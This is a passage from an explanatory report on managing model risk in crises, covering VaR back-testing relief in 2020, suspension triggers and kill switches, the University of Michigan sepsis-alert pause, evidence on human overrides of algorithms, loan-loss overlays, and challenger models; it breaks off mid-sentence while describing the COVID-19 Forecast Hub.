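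US, euro-area and UK supervisors suspended or offset the penalty within weeks. US regulators let banks keep their multiplier from 31 December 2019 until the end of September 2020 (OCC, *Market Risk*, 2020), which lowered market risk capital requirements by about $3.3 billion, or 9 percent. They later disregarded every exception from 6 to 27 March. The European Central Bank kept the penalty but announced in April that it would reduce another multiplier to offset it (ECB, 2020). The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the penalty by cutting a separate requirement, for risks that their VaR models left out, by the same amount. In September it ended that arrangement and told banks to apply for permission to exclude exceptions that did not result from faults in their models (PRA, *Update to the temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions*, 2020).

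Abboud and colleagues defend the relief by comparing the banks' models with several standard VaR models, which they ran on a simple mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best of these, a GARCH model that updated its data and parameters every day, had six exceptions in the quarter, and historical simulation had nine. The banks' models did about as well as the best standard model, on much more complicated portfolios, so Abboud and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the markets, not the models. They acknowledge that the banks' habit of setting VaR too high in calm times may explain part of their models' good performance.

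This is a good argument against fining the banks, but it doesn't justify trusting their models. If losses exceed a VaR ten times as often as stated, traders and managers shouldn't rely on it the next morning, whoever is to blame. The relief dealt with the fine and left each bank to decide whether to keep relying on its model. The same experiment also suggests that the banks had problems to fix. A GARCH model that kept its 2019 parameters had nine exceptions instead of six, and one that also received its data a week late had 11.

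Exceptions did not mean that the banks were in distress, just as they had not identified the failing banks in 2008. The largest banks' trading was profitable overall in March 2020, because they earned more on new trades than they lost on existing positions. A warning about the model therefore shouldn't be treated as a warning about the bank, as it is when exceptions lead to a capital penalty.

The prospect of a penalty can persuade a bank to build a better model before a crash, although the penalty can't improve the model during one. If banks expect supervisors to cancel the penalty in every crash, they have less reason to prepare. *Fortunes of VAR*, in FX Markets, reported that risk managers again saw the extra capital as unjust when the war in Ukraine caused new exceptions. The newer Basel standard avoids much of the problem by calculating capital from stressed conditions alone, so the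 requirement should stay fairly stable when markets become volatile. It keeps a multiplier that rises with exceptions, but lets supervisors waive it.

### Choosing a trigger

How many false alarms an institution should accept depends on the response. Let p be the chance that the model has broken down, given the signal. Suspending it is worthwhile if

p × (harm from relying on a broken model) > (1 − p) × (harm from suspending a sound one)

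If relying on a broken model does ten times as much harm as suspending a working one, the institution should suspend the model whenever p, the probability that it is broken, is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. In the example of the 1,000 VaR models, 56 of 153 alarms were real, or 37 percent, so the institution should act on an alarm even though most alarms are false.

The inequality also favours mild responses, because they reduce the harm from a false alarm. A bank can partly suspend a system by moving it down the four degrees of reliance, for example by requiring an officer's signature for limits that used to take effect automatically. With AI agents, if the bank has separated the language model's reasoning from the ordinary software that carries out its decisions, it can disconnect the software and keep using the model's advice. The Bank of England's AI Consortium discussed this kind of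 separation in June 2026, and members thought the technical means of building guardrails were increasingly well established.

An institution needs to fix the trigger for suspending a model before a crisis, because the people who decide during one have reasons to wait. The model's owner doesn't want to admit failure, the business needs limits by the evening, and one more day of data always seems worthwhile. A fixed threshold removes the argument over whether to wait. But it covers only signals that someone thought to measure, so the institution also needs a person with the authority to suspend a model when no trigger has fired.

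### Fallbacks and kill switches

The Bank of England supervisors thought that a check every six months might be too slow for AI models that recalibrate themselves. A model that recalibrates weekly would change 26 times between checks. They suggested clear numerical triggers for a new validation. Because a model might deteriorate too fast to repair, they also suggested that firms consider pre-approved fallback or challenger models and, "in extremis, kill switches", controls that stop a system at once.

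These are suggestions rather than requirements. Advance approval is probably the most useful part, since a bank can rarely validate a new model properly during a crisis.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* includes a fallback for trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at 99 percent, or more than 30 at 97.5 percent, must calculate its capital with the regulators' standard formula instead of its own model. A missing VaR figure counts as an exception, so a desk can't avoid the test by failing to produce one. A companion test checks whether the model tracks actual gains and losses. Desks that lose their model by failing this test must pass both tests to get it back, including a review of 12 months of exceptions.

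Few institutions outside finance have a rule this definite, but it is too slow for a crisis. In the example of the portfolio whose volatility doubled, the bank should expect about 11 exceptions in the first year, so the desk would quite likely never reach 13, even though its VaR was far too low for months.

The AI Consortium's members proposed a more general sequence for AI systems that stop behaving as expected: identify the type of failure, find the signals that reveal it, gather the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply predefined controls to contain it. That order suits errors that spread slowly between firms better than an outage at a shared provider, where members thought contagion could unfold within minutes. An institution facing irreversible harm should contain the failure before diagnosing it.

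### The hospital that paused its sepsis alert

The best-documented suspension of an AI system in a crisis took place at the University of Michigan's hospital in April 2020. The hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a large vendor of medical records software, to warn staff about sepsis. The model gave patients a score from 0 to 100, meant to be their percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours, and a score of 6 set off an alert.

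The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient. It did so because of a stream of spurious alerts, according to a letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. Covid had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis from the one in the model's data. The hospital's clinical AI committee, whose chair co-wrote the letter, decided to pause the alerts.

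The first signal came from nurses, who reported more alerts than they could handle. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later measured the increase in alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 percent three weeks before the first Covid case to 21 percent three weeks after it. Over the same six weeks, the number of patients fell by 35 percent as hospitals cancelled routine surgery, but the daily number of alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363.

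The usual drift measure might have stayed quiet. If a hospital had sorted its patients into those with and without an alert, the move from 9 to 21 percent would have given a PSI of only

(0.21 − 0.09) × ln(0.21/0.09) + (0.79 − 0.91) × ln(0.79/0.91) ≈ 0.12

which lenders would call a small change. An index for patients' temperatures or diagnoses might have been higher. Still, 43 percent more alerts can overwhelm a ward without looking dramatic as a statistic, so a trigger based on the number of alerts each nurse can answer would have served this hospital better.

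Nobody has established that the model's accuracy collapsed. Wong and colleagues didn't measure it, and they point out that the remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But even correct alerts are disruptive if staff can't respond to them all. The nurses could tell that the alerts were unworkable without knowing whether they were accurate, and the committee suspended the model without waiting to find out.

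Suspending the model probably did little harm, because it had performed poorly before the pandemic. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reported that the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases in data from 2018 and 2019. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that it did no better than chance on information recorded before patients had received any tests or treatment. Much of its apparent skill may have come from picking up what doctors already suspected. The pandemic exposed the burden of the alerts, but ordinary monitoring could have revealed the model's inaccuracy earlier.

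The hospital also had advantages that many institutions lack. Nurses had somewhere to send their complaints, and a committee had the authority to act on them. Staff could fall back on diagnosing sepsis themselves, which they practised every day. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for clinicians to report problems, and telling them what happened to each report. They also suggest running a model with its output hidden from clinicians before using it in a new setting. A hospital could bring back a suspended model the same way, by comparing its hidden alerts with patients' outcomes until the results justify showing the alerts again.

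### When the fallback is worse

The fallback that replaces a suspended model may do more harm than the model would have. The decision to suspend can be close, as in the example of the bank with 1,000 customers. Suppose the bank's model cuts the credit of every late payer, and its fallback is to leave all limits unchanged. Wrongly cutting off a sound firm costs the bank one unit, and letting a failing firm keep its credit costs five.

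| | Sound firms cut off | Failing firms that keep credit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year, model | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Normal year, fallback | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Shutdown, model | 540 | 40 | 740 |
| Shutdown, fallback | 0 | 100 | 500 |

In a normal year the fallback costs five times as much as the model, but in the shutdown it costs less, so the bank should suspend the model. If a failing firm cost 12 units instead of five, the model would cost 1,020 in the shutdown and the fallback 1,200. The bank should then keep a model it knows is badly wrong, at least until it has something better. The two cost the same when a failing firm costs nine units. A bank can calculate this in advance for a few invented crises, but in a real one it won't know how many late payers are sound.

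A fallback may also fail because nobody has used it for years. The spreadsheet may refer to products the bank no longer sells, the person who understood it may have retired, and the officers may have lost the skill of setting limits unaided. The bank can address this by running the fallback on an ordinary day a few times a year. Each run costs the bank something, but it reveals broken parts and provides an estimate of how much worse the fallback is, which the bank needs to choose a trigger.

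### Systems that are hard to switch off

The sepsis alert was easy to pause because it did little except notify staff. A credit model, however, may supply figures for loan prices, loss reserves and reports to supervisors. If it stops, some of the systems that use those figures stop too, and others may keep using the last figures they received without warning anyone. A kill switch gives little protection if nobody dares to use it, so before relying on one, a bank has to trace where each output goes and decide what every recipient will use instead.

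Renting AI also makes a bank dependent on its vendor. Consortium members who examined reliance on AI providers found few alternative suppliers of models and computing power, although they surveyed their own professional contacts. If ten of a bank's systems run on one vendor's language model, switching that model off shuts down all ten. A second vendor's model would help only if the bank had already adapted its systems to it and tested them.

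Suspending a model can also spread trouble to other firms, because active trading systems help to absorb small shocks. If 20 banks all suspend their trading models when volatility doubles, each decision is prudent on its own, but together they remove most of the buyers at once. Banks could reduce this danger by choosing different triggers, or by having systems stop selling before they stop buying when they shut down. Supervisors are better placed than any single bank to see whether the triggers coincide.

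Central banks could also use triggers, for example to start the automatic crisis lending that Danielsson favours. They would have to choose a threshold, as with a VaR test, but with larger sums at stake. If it is too low, the central bank lends during ordinary dips and encourages firms to take more risk, and if it is too high, the money arrives after the firms have sold their assets. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) suggest in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that this lending might also have to cover large non-banks, against collateral on terms fixed beforehand.

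## Human overrides and adjustments

Suspending a model removes it for everyone, but its errors often affect only some customers. The credit-limit system may work for most customers but misjudge a firm that an officer knows paid late only because its own customers did. The officer can override the output, departing from it in that one case. If the bank thinks the system is wrong in the same way about thousands of firms, it can apply an overlay, an adjustment to all of those outputs, such as halving every estimated chance of default. A bad overlay harms more customers than a bad override because it is wrong about everyone it covers, but a bank can write one in an afternoon, whereas its ten officers would need four weeks to review 2,400 recommendations properly.

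### When an override is worth making

The inequality for suspending a model also works for a single override. Let C be the cost of overriding a model that is sound in this case, G the harm that an override prevents if the model is wrong, and p the chance that it is wrong. An override is worthwhile when p × G > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + G)

With C = 1 and G = 4, the threshold is 20 percent, so the officer should sometimes override a recommendation that is probably right. The formula assumes that the officer's alternative works whenever the model is wrong. If it works only half the time, an override saves 2 on average instead of 4, and the threshold rises to 33 percent.

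Officers don't know p, but their doubts are evidence about it. Suppose the system is wrong in 5 percent of cases on ordinary days and 30 percent in a crisis. A skilled officer doubts 60 percent of the wrong recommendations and 10 percent of the right ones. A weak officer doubts 30 percent of the wrong ones and 20 percent of the right ones. The table shows how likely the system is to be wrong, depending on whether the officer doubts its recommendation.

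| | Ordinary day, officer doubts | Crisis, officer doubts | Crisis, officer has no doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled officer | 24 percent | 72 percent | 16 percent |
| Weak officer | 7 percent | 39 percent | 27 percent |

On an ordinary day, only the skilled officer's doubts justify an override. In a crisis, all the recommendations the weak officer reviews exceed the 20 percent threshold for overriding, whether or not the officer doubts them, so this officer should follow none of them. The bank then needs to suspend the system or apply an overlay, because case-by-case review adds too little.

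Evidence that people override AI systems badly on ordinary days does not prove that their overrides would do harm in a crisis. It does show how well they can tell when a model is wrong, which matters both on ordinary days and in a crisis.

### Judges, merchants and forecasters

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 12 percent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 percent of those where it recommended detention.

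Those decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released almost everyone, so the outcomes of their cases can be used to estimate roughly how the whole group would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues used this estimate to compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look better or worse than the algorithm.

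In pretrial release decisions, judges' overrides of an algorithm's recommendations raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides no better than random choices. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm, although they had no more experience than their colleagues. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. When surveyed, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. They detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

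That last finding is worrying for crises, which are full of vivid events. But these judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A credit officer with time to phone a finance director has a better chance of learning something that isn't in the model's data.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha report an experiment at a car-parts retailer that let its merchants, the staff who decide what to stock, override a data-driven tool. The overrides cut profitability by 5.77 percent on average, but they raised profits on products in their growth stage and lowered them on mature and declining ones. Growing products have short sales histories, so people probably helped most where the tool had the least data.

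In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let 24 merchants change the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm used for 17,476 products. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that profitability rose by 4.92 percent compared with full automation. Only 3 percent of the products were in their growth stage, so new products are unlikely to explain the whole gain. The result may have been better because the merchants corrected an input and left the algorithm to work out the consequences. A bank could similarly let an officer tell the credit system that a firm's late payment has an innocent explanation, instead of asking the officer to set a new credit limit.

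The largest collection of everyday adjustments comes from supply-chain companies. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four British-based firms, where staff adjusted an average of 75 percent of forecasts. At the three non-retail firms, adjustments cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from large adjustments, while small ones achieved little and sometimes made forecasts worse. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found the same pattern for small adjustments in their fuller analysis, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that large changes take nerve, so people make them only when they have good information.

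The direction of an adjustment mattered even more. More than a third of the upward adjustments at those three firms should have been downward, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute to optimism, some of it picked up from colleagues in sales. If the firms had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points instead of 3.6.

At the fourth firm, a retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32 to 65 percent. The forecasters were estimating how much stock would cover almost any level of demand, not predicting sales, but they called both numbers a forecast. An institution can't tell whether overrides help until it has decided what the output is supposed to mean.

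### When people and AI work together

Whether people improve on a model depends heavily on which of them is better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured results with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. The combination beat people working alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two, person or AI alone, by 0.23.

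Combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made performance worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with the same design and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |
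| Classifying images of birds | 81 percent | 73 percent | 90 percent |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Giving people explanations or the AI's stated confidence made no significant difference on average.

A crisis could move a task from the top row of that table to the bottom row, because the model gets worse and the person may not. The crisis could also make both perform worse. The difficulty of the tasks in these experiments stayed the same, so the results don't show how quickly people would notice that the model's judgments were no longer better than their own.

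Newer studies broadly agree. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several clinical trials. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In another, doctors who used it managed patients better but took longer, and they did not automatically beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial found the same pattern whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so on ordinary days human reviewers probably make results worse more often. Groups that combine people and AI systems may do better than a lone reviewer, since the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an advantage for such groups.

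In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the share exceeded 25 percent. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger. This only describes a small sample, but the hurried credit officers may follow the same pattern, giving in to the system no more often in a crisis but making larger errors when they do.

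Oversight of AI agents has a related weakness. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people checked work that agents had done in code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task while their success at finding defects varied widely, so a bank would learn little by asking its officers how sure they are. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate.

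### Staff who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence on the other side comes from a real malfunction. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016, a model has given its call workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the model wrong inputs, which made some scores too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

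Workers' decisions shifted after the model was introduced, which shows that they followed it to some extent. But they were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. The extra investigations were worthwhile, because more than half of them led the county to offer the family services, while 15 percent of the rest did. When the displayed score made an investigation nominally mandatory, workers ordered one 66 percent of the time, but only 57 percent of the time when the correct score was below the mandatory level.

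De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the hotline helped. Workers could still hear the call and look up the family's records, so they had correct information even when the model's inputs were wrong. They had also learned the job before the model was introduced. It is unclear whether people hired afterwards would do as well.

The case is also limited as evidence about crises, because the fault corrupted the model's inputs and the call workers could check those against the records. In a crisis, the inputs may be accurate while their meaning has changed, as when late payment stops predicting default. The records would then match the inputs, and an officer would have to question whether the inputs still predict the outcome, which the call workers never had to do.

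In June 2017, the risk tool that officers used in a US immigration detention system stopped recommending release, so it began to recommend detention much more often. According to *Risk assessment as policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule the officers who did. The institution may have wanted that result, so this isn't a clean test of whether officers noticed the change. Still, two layers of human review did little to offset a large shift in the tool's output.

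Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary conditions. The bail study's data stop in March 2020, when the pandemic ended the in-person interviews that the algorithm depended on and the court stopped using it. In the newer experiments, the closest thing to a shock is a jump in demand. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who could revise a language model's stock orders departed from its advice most just after demand had spiked, and their revisions improved results. The Bank of England's staff also beat their models at estimating current growth during the pandemic. These results are encouraging, but a sudden rise in blazer sales is a mild shock, and the Bank's staff had more than two minutes per decision.

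### Overlays on loan losses in the pandemic

Banks have to set money aside for loans they expect to go bad, and large banks calculate the amount with models that take forecasts of growth and unemployment as inputs. In 2020 output collapsed, but government support and postponed repayments kept defaults low, so models fitted to earlier recessions predicted losses that weren't occurring. When economies rebounded the next year, the same models were likely to predict very few losses, although some firms had survived only on support that was about to end. Banks adjusted for both problems with overlays, which are changes made to a model's results based on human judgment.

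Suppose a bank has £10 billion of loans and loses 40 percent of each loan that defaults. In 2020 its model predicts that 5 percent will default, which means losses of £200 million. Managers expect state support to prevent half of those defaults, so they subtract £100 million. In 2021 the model predicts that 1 percent will default, which means losses of £40 million. Managers expect 2.5 percent to default once the support ends, so they add £60 million. The bank sets aside £100 million both times, although the model's estimate fell by 80 percent.

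When managers adjust a model's loss estimate, they may be exercising excellent judgement or simply trying to keep profits steady. The final figure is the same either way, so only the reasons they recorded at the time and the losses that eventually occur can show which it was.

Overlays suit loan losses better than credit limits. Only the total matters for a loss provision, so an overlay that is too high for airlines and too low for supermarkets by the same amount does no harm. Each credit limit, however, has to suit a particular firm. Doubling every limit that the system had cut would help sound firms that paid late as well as failing ones, and it would not affect an airline whose limit the system should have cut but had not.

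Supervisors accepted that banks needed overlays but wanted controls on them. In March 2020 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) told banks that their loss estimates should account for government support. When the PRA drew up its principles on model risk, some banks worried that strict rules would discourage overlays. It amended the text in 2023 to acknowledge overlays as an important tool for risks that models miss, provided that governance is robust.

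In April 2026 the authority extended those principles to the models that banks with their own capital models use in stress tests, including many loan-loss models. Lagan, in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, a guide by the consultancy Grant Thornton, advises that every overlay on modelled losses should now have a documented reason, a sign-off and a defined trigger for reducing or removing it. Lagan adds that banks rarely have such controls for overlays specific to stress tests. Banks should also track overlays that recur on the same model, since repeated corrections may indicate a design flaw. Bernanke found the same habit at the Bank of England, where judgement masked the models' problems.

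A removal trigger is hard to write unless the bank has said what the overlay is for. The bank in the example could decide to drop its £60 million overlay once government support had been gone for a year and defaults had stayed below 1.5 percent. An overlay justified by "economic uncertainty" gives the bank no clear point at which to remove it.

### Zillow Offers

People can also make a model's errors worse. Zillow, a US property-listings company, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought houses, repaired them and resold them within months, using an algorithm to estimate what each would sell for. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business. It had written down the value of its houses by about $300 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. Management blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

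Journalists reported that the algorithm's forecasts were only part of the problem, because staff had raised its offers so that the company would buy more houses. If so, the higher offers added to the losses from forecast errors. Suppose the algorithm expects a house to sell for $330,000 and the company needs $25,000 for repairs and fees. An offer of $300,000 would leave a profit of $5,000. If staff add $10,000 to win the deal, the company loses $5,000 even if the forecast is perfect, and $15,000 if the house sells for $10,000 less than expected.

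Outsiders cannot tell how much of the loss came from each source, but a firm that stored the algorithm's original offer alongside the final one could quickly work this out. The reported changes also suited a business trying to grow, as did the upward adjustments in the companies Fildes and Goodwin studied.

### Why people are least ready when they are most needed

The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation leaves people badly placed to take over. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator the rest, which is usually the hardest part. The operator is supposed to step in when the system fails, but gets little practice because failures are rare. Bainbridge therefore argued that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in operator training.

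*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates two jobs for the people overseeing an AI system. One is detecting an error and deciding whether to override it. The other is handover, which means taking over the task when the system has failed or reached its limits. Working with a good model gradually weakens both skills.

The credit officers' first job is to detect bad recommendations. On a normal day, each of the ten officers sees six recommendations. If 1 percent are wrong, an officer sees a bad one about once every 17 working days and learns from the rest that signing is safe. In the crisis, each officer gets 240 recommendations a day. If 30 percent are wrong, 72 of them are bad, a rate the officer's experience has not prepared them for.

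Automation bias is the tendency to lean on automated output and discount contrary evidence. People can miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, as with the airline whose limit was left unchanged, or act on bad advice, as with the cut to the sound firm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists aviation and medical diagnosis among the fields with evidence of this bias, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Careful staff can have this bias too, because it is a sensible response to a system that is nearly always right.

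People can take over from an AI only if they can still do the job unaided. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this ability might fade quickly. The study looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in about 28 percent of examinations done without the AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in about 22 percent in the three months after.

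The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. It also measured a visual skill, and a credit officer's judgement may fade more slowly. But if the effect is real, it appeared within months, in experienced doctors, and a hospital would discover it only when the AI stopped working.

Institutions can preserve some of the skill by having staff decide a sample of cases before they see the model's output. This also produces a record of how well people decide without the model, which the decision rule needs. A bank could also add a few deliberately wrong recommendations to each officer's queue, so that officers see errors more often than once every 17 days. There is little evidence from real crises for either measure. Both take time every ordinary day, so managers will be tempted to drop them.

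### Who may override, and in which direction

Under one design rule, anyone could make a decision more cautious, but loosening one would require independent approval, a written record and an expiry date. This rule follows from the formula for C and G. Suppose that wrongly refusing a loan costs 1 and wrongly granting it costs 9. To refuse a loan that the model would grant, an officer needs to think there is at least a 10 percent chance that the model is wrong, but to grant one that the model would refuse, the officer needs to think the chance is at least 90 percent. Few people can be that sure on their own, so a second person should examine the evidence.

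The forecasting companies' experience supports the idea, since they would have done far better if they had allowed only downward adjustments. Zillow's experience also supports it, if the reports are right. In December 2006, managers at Goldman Sachs used their freedom to be cautious when they cut the firm's exposure to mortgages.

In Allegheny County's child-welfare screening, when a child's risk score reaches the mandatory level, a call worker can open an investigation alone but needs a supervisor's approval to decline one. The approval step slowed overrides but still allowed them. Workers and supervisors declined to investigate about a third of these reports, more often when the score was wrong.

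A choice that is cautious for the decision-maker can harm others. Cutting a firm's credit limit protects the bank but may ruin the firm, especially if other banks cut at the same time. In a bail court, detention protects the judge and the public at the defendant's expense. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Fear pushes people towards choices they can defend, and people are often afraid in a crisis, so a rule that makes only those choices easy will lead to too many of them.

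A better version would let officers act alone only when their action can be undone. Any officer could stop a change from taking effect, leaving yesterday's limit in place for a day or two. Cutting a limit and raising it would both need approval, because either can do lasting damage. Keeping the old limit isn't always safe, as the airline example shows, but a short delay usually does less harm than a wrong cut, and another officer can end it. A hospital might similarly let any nurse call a doctor to a patient the model ranks as safe, but require a second opinion before anyone ignores an alert for a high-risk patient.

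Independent approval helps only if the approver judges each request on its merits. Suppose 40 percent of the officers' requests to raise a limit are mistaken. An approver who rejects 70 percent of the mistaken requests and 20 percent of the sound ones reduces the share of mistakes among approved requests to 20 percent. One who approves every request leaves it at 40 percent and adds a delay. Approvers, like officers, run out of time in a crisis, so the bank should name substitutes beforehand and decide what happens to requests that nobody has reviewed by the evening.

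Firms tend to overestimate how well they keep records. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69 percent of companies said they noted the reasons for their adjustments, yet none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes logging every exchange between an expert and an AI system in eight standard fields, including the recommendation, the reasons given for it, whether the expert overrode it and what the expert chose instead. Software would fill in the fields, so staff would have no extra forms to complete. Tempest-Walters has not yet shown that such logs predict harm, and the method relies on a language model to grade other models' advice.

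Even with good records, a bank may not be able to tell in advance which of its officers resemble the 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues had about 610 cases per judge, and their estimates for individual judges were still mostly too imprecise to pick out the good ones. A bank is more likely to learn which kinds of override work, such as those based on a phone call to the firm, than which officers to trust.

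Override records can also provide an early warning during a crisis. If officers normally override 5 percent of recommendations and the share reaches 20 percent by noon, the bank can use the increase as a trigger to review the whole system without waiting for defaults. This only works if officers feel free to override and have time to think, so a low rate is not reassuring when each officer has two minutes per case.

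Expiry dates should apply to cautious overrides too, although the design rule requires them only for loose ones. Like small weekly recalibrations, small cuts in lending can add up over a year to a total far larger than anyone decided on. If each cut lapses after 30 days unless an officer renews it with a new reason, most will expire once the crisis ends.

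## Challenger models and simple backstops

An officer with two minutes to judge a model's recommendation has little to compare it with. A challenger model, which runs beside the model in use to test it and sometimes to replace it, provides a second estimate. Institutions can also set a backstop, a simple limit that applies regardless of the models' output and so gives some protection even if every model is wrong.

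### How a challenger runs

Each night, the bank in the credit-limit example could run the same customers' records through both its current system and a challenger. Only the current system's limits would take effect, so a bad challenger would do no harm. The bank would store both sets of estimates and compare them with the defaults that later occur.

The bank needs a rule for what happens when the two models disagree. Suppose that on ordinary nights their estimates differ by a factor of more than two for 3 percent of firms. Officers could review those firms first, and the bank could review the whole system if the share passed 10 percent. The bank would see the disagreement the same night, whereas defaults take months to appear. Hurried officers could also use it to choose which of 2,400 recommendations to read, instead of relying only on the ranking from the system in doubt.

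The bank also needs a rule for replacing its model with a challenger. It should compare the two models' errors on their worst days separately, because choosing the one with the lower average error could favour a model like the earlier example, which was badly wrong on five days a year.

Recent success is also a weak reason to switch. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of this kind on Covid forecasts for five European countries. Each week, the rule combined only the models with the best scores over the previous four weeks. It did not consistently do better than combining every model, possibly because the models' relative performance kept changing.

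The current system also determines which outcomes the bank sees. If the system refuses a firm credit and the challenger would have lent, nobody finds out whether the firm would have repaid. The bank could follow the challenger's advice for a small random share of customers, but then it would lose money on the challenger's mistakes.

Giving both models the same inputs allows a fair comparison of their methods, but it also gives them the same blind spots. If both receive only payment records, neither can detect that an airline's planes have stopped flying. A challenger meant to catch that needs different data, such as daily ticket sales. The challenger itself can be simple, since a simple volatility model rivalled the banks' value-at-risk models in 2008.

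### Why diversity matters more than number

An institution can also average several models. Suppose that N models are equally good, that each one's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The table gives the result as a multiple of σ².

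| Correlation between errors | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Averaging five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 cuts the typical error by 40 percent, because the variance falls to 0.36σ² and the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. With a correlation of 0.9, five models cut it by only 4 percent. Adding more models never brings the variance below ρσ², so two models with a correlation of 0.2 do better than a thousand with a correlation of 0.9.

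The formula assumes that the models have no shared bias. If all five forecast 3 points too low, so does their average. An institution also has to estimate ρ from past errors, most of them from ordinary days. In a crisis ρ can rise, because models trained on the same calm years tend to miss the same shock in the same direction.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The largest test of combined forecasts in a real crisis began in April 2020, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Dozens of teams submitted weekly forecasts, and the Hub combined them into one. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead from 28 models, including a baseline that repeated the latest week's figure with a wide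 margin of error.

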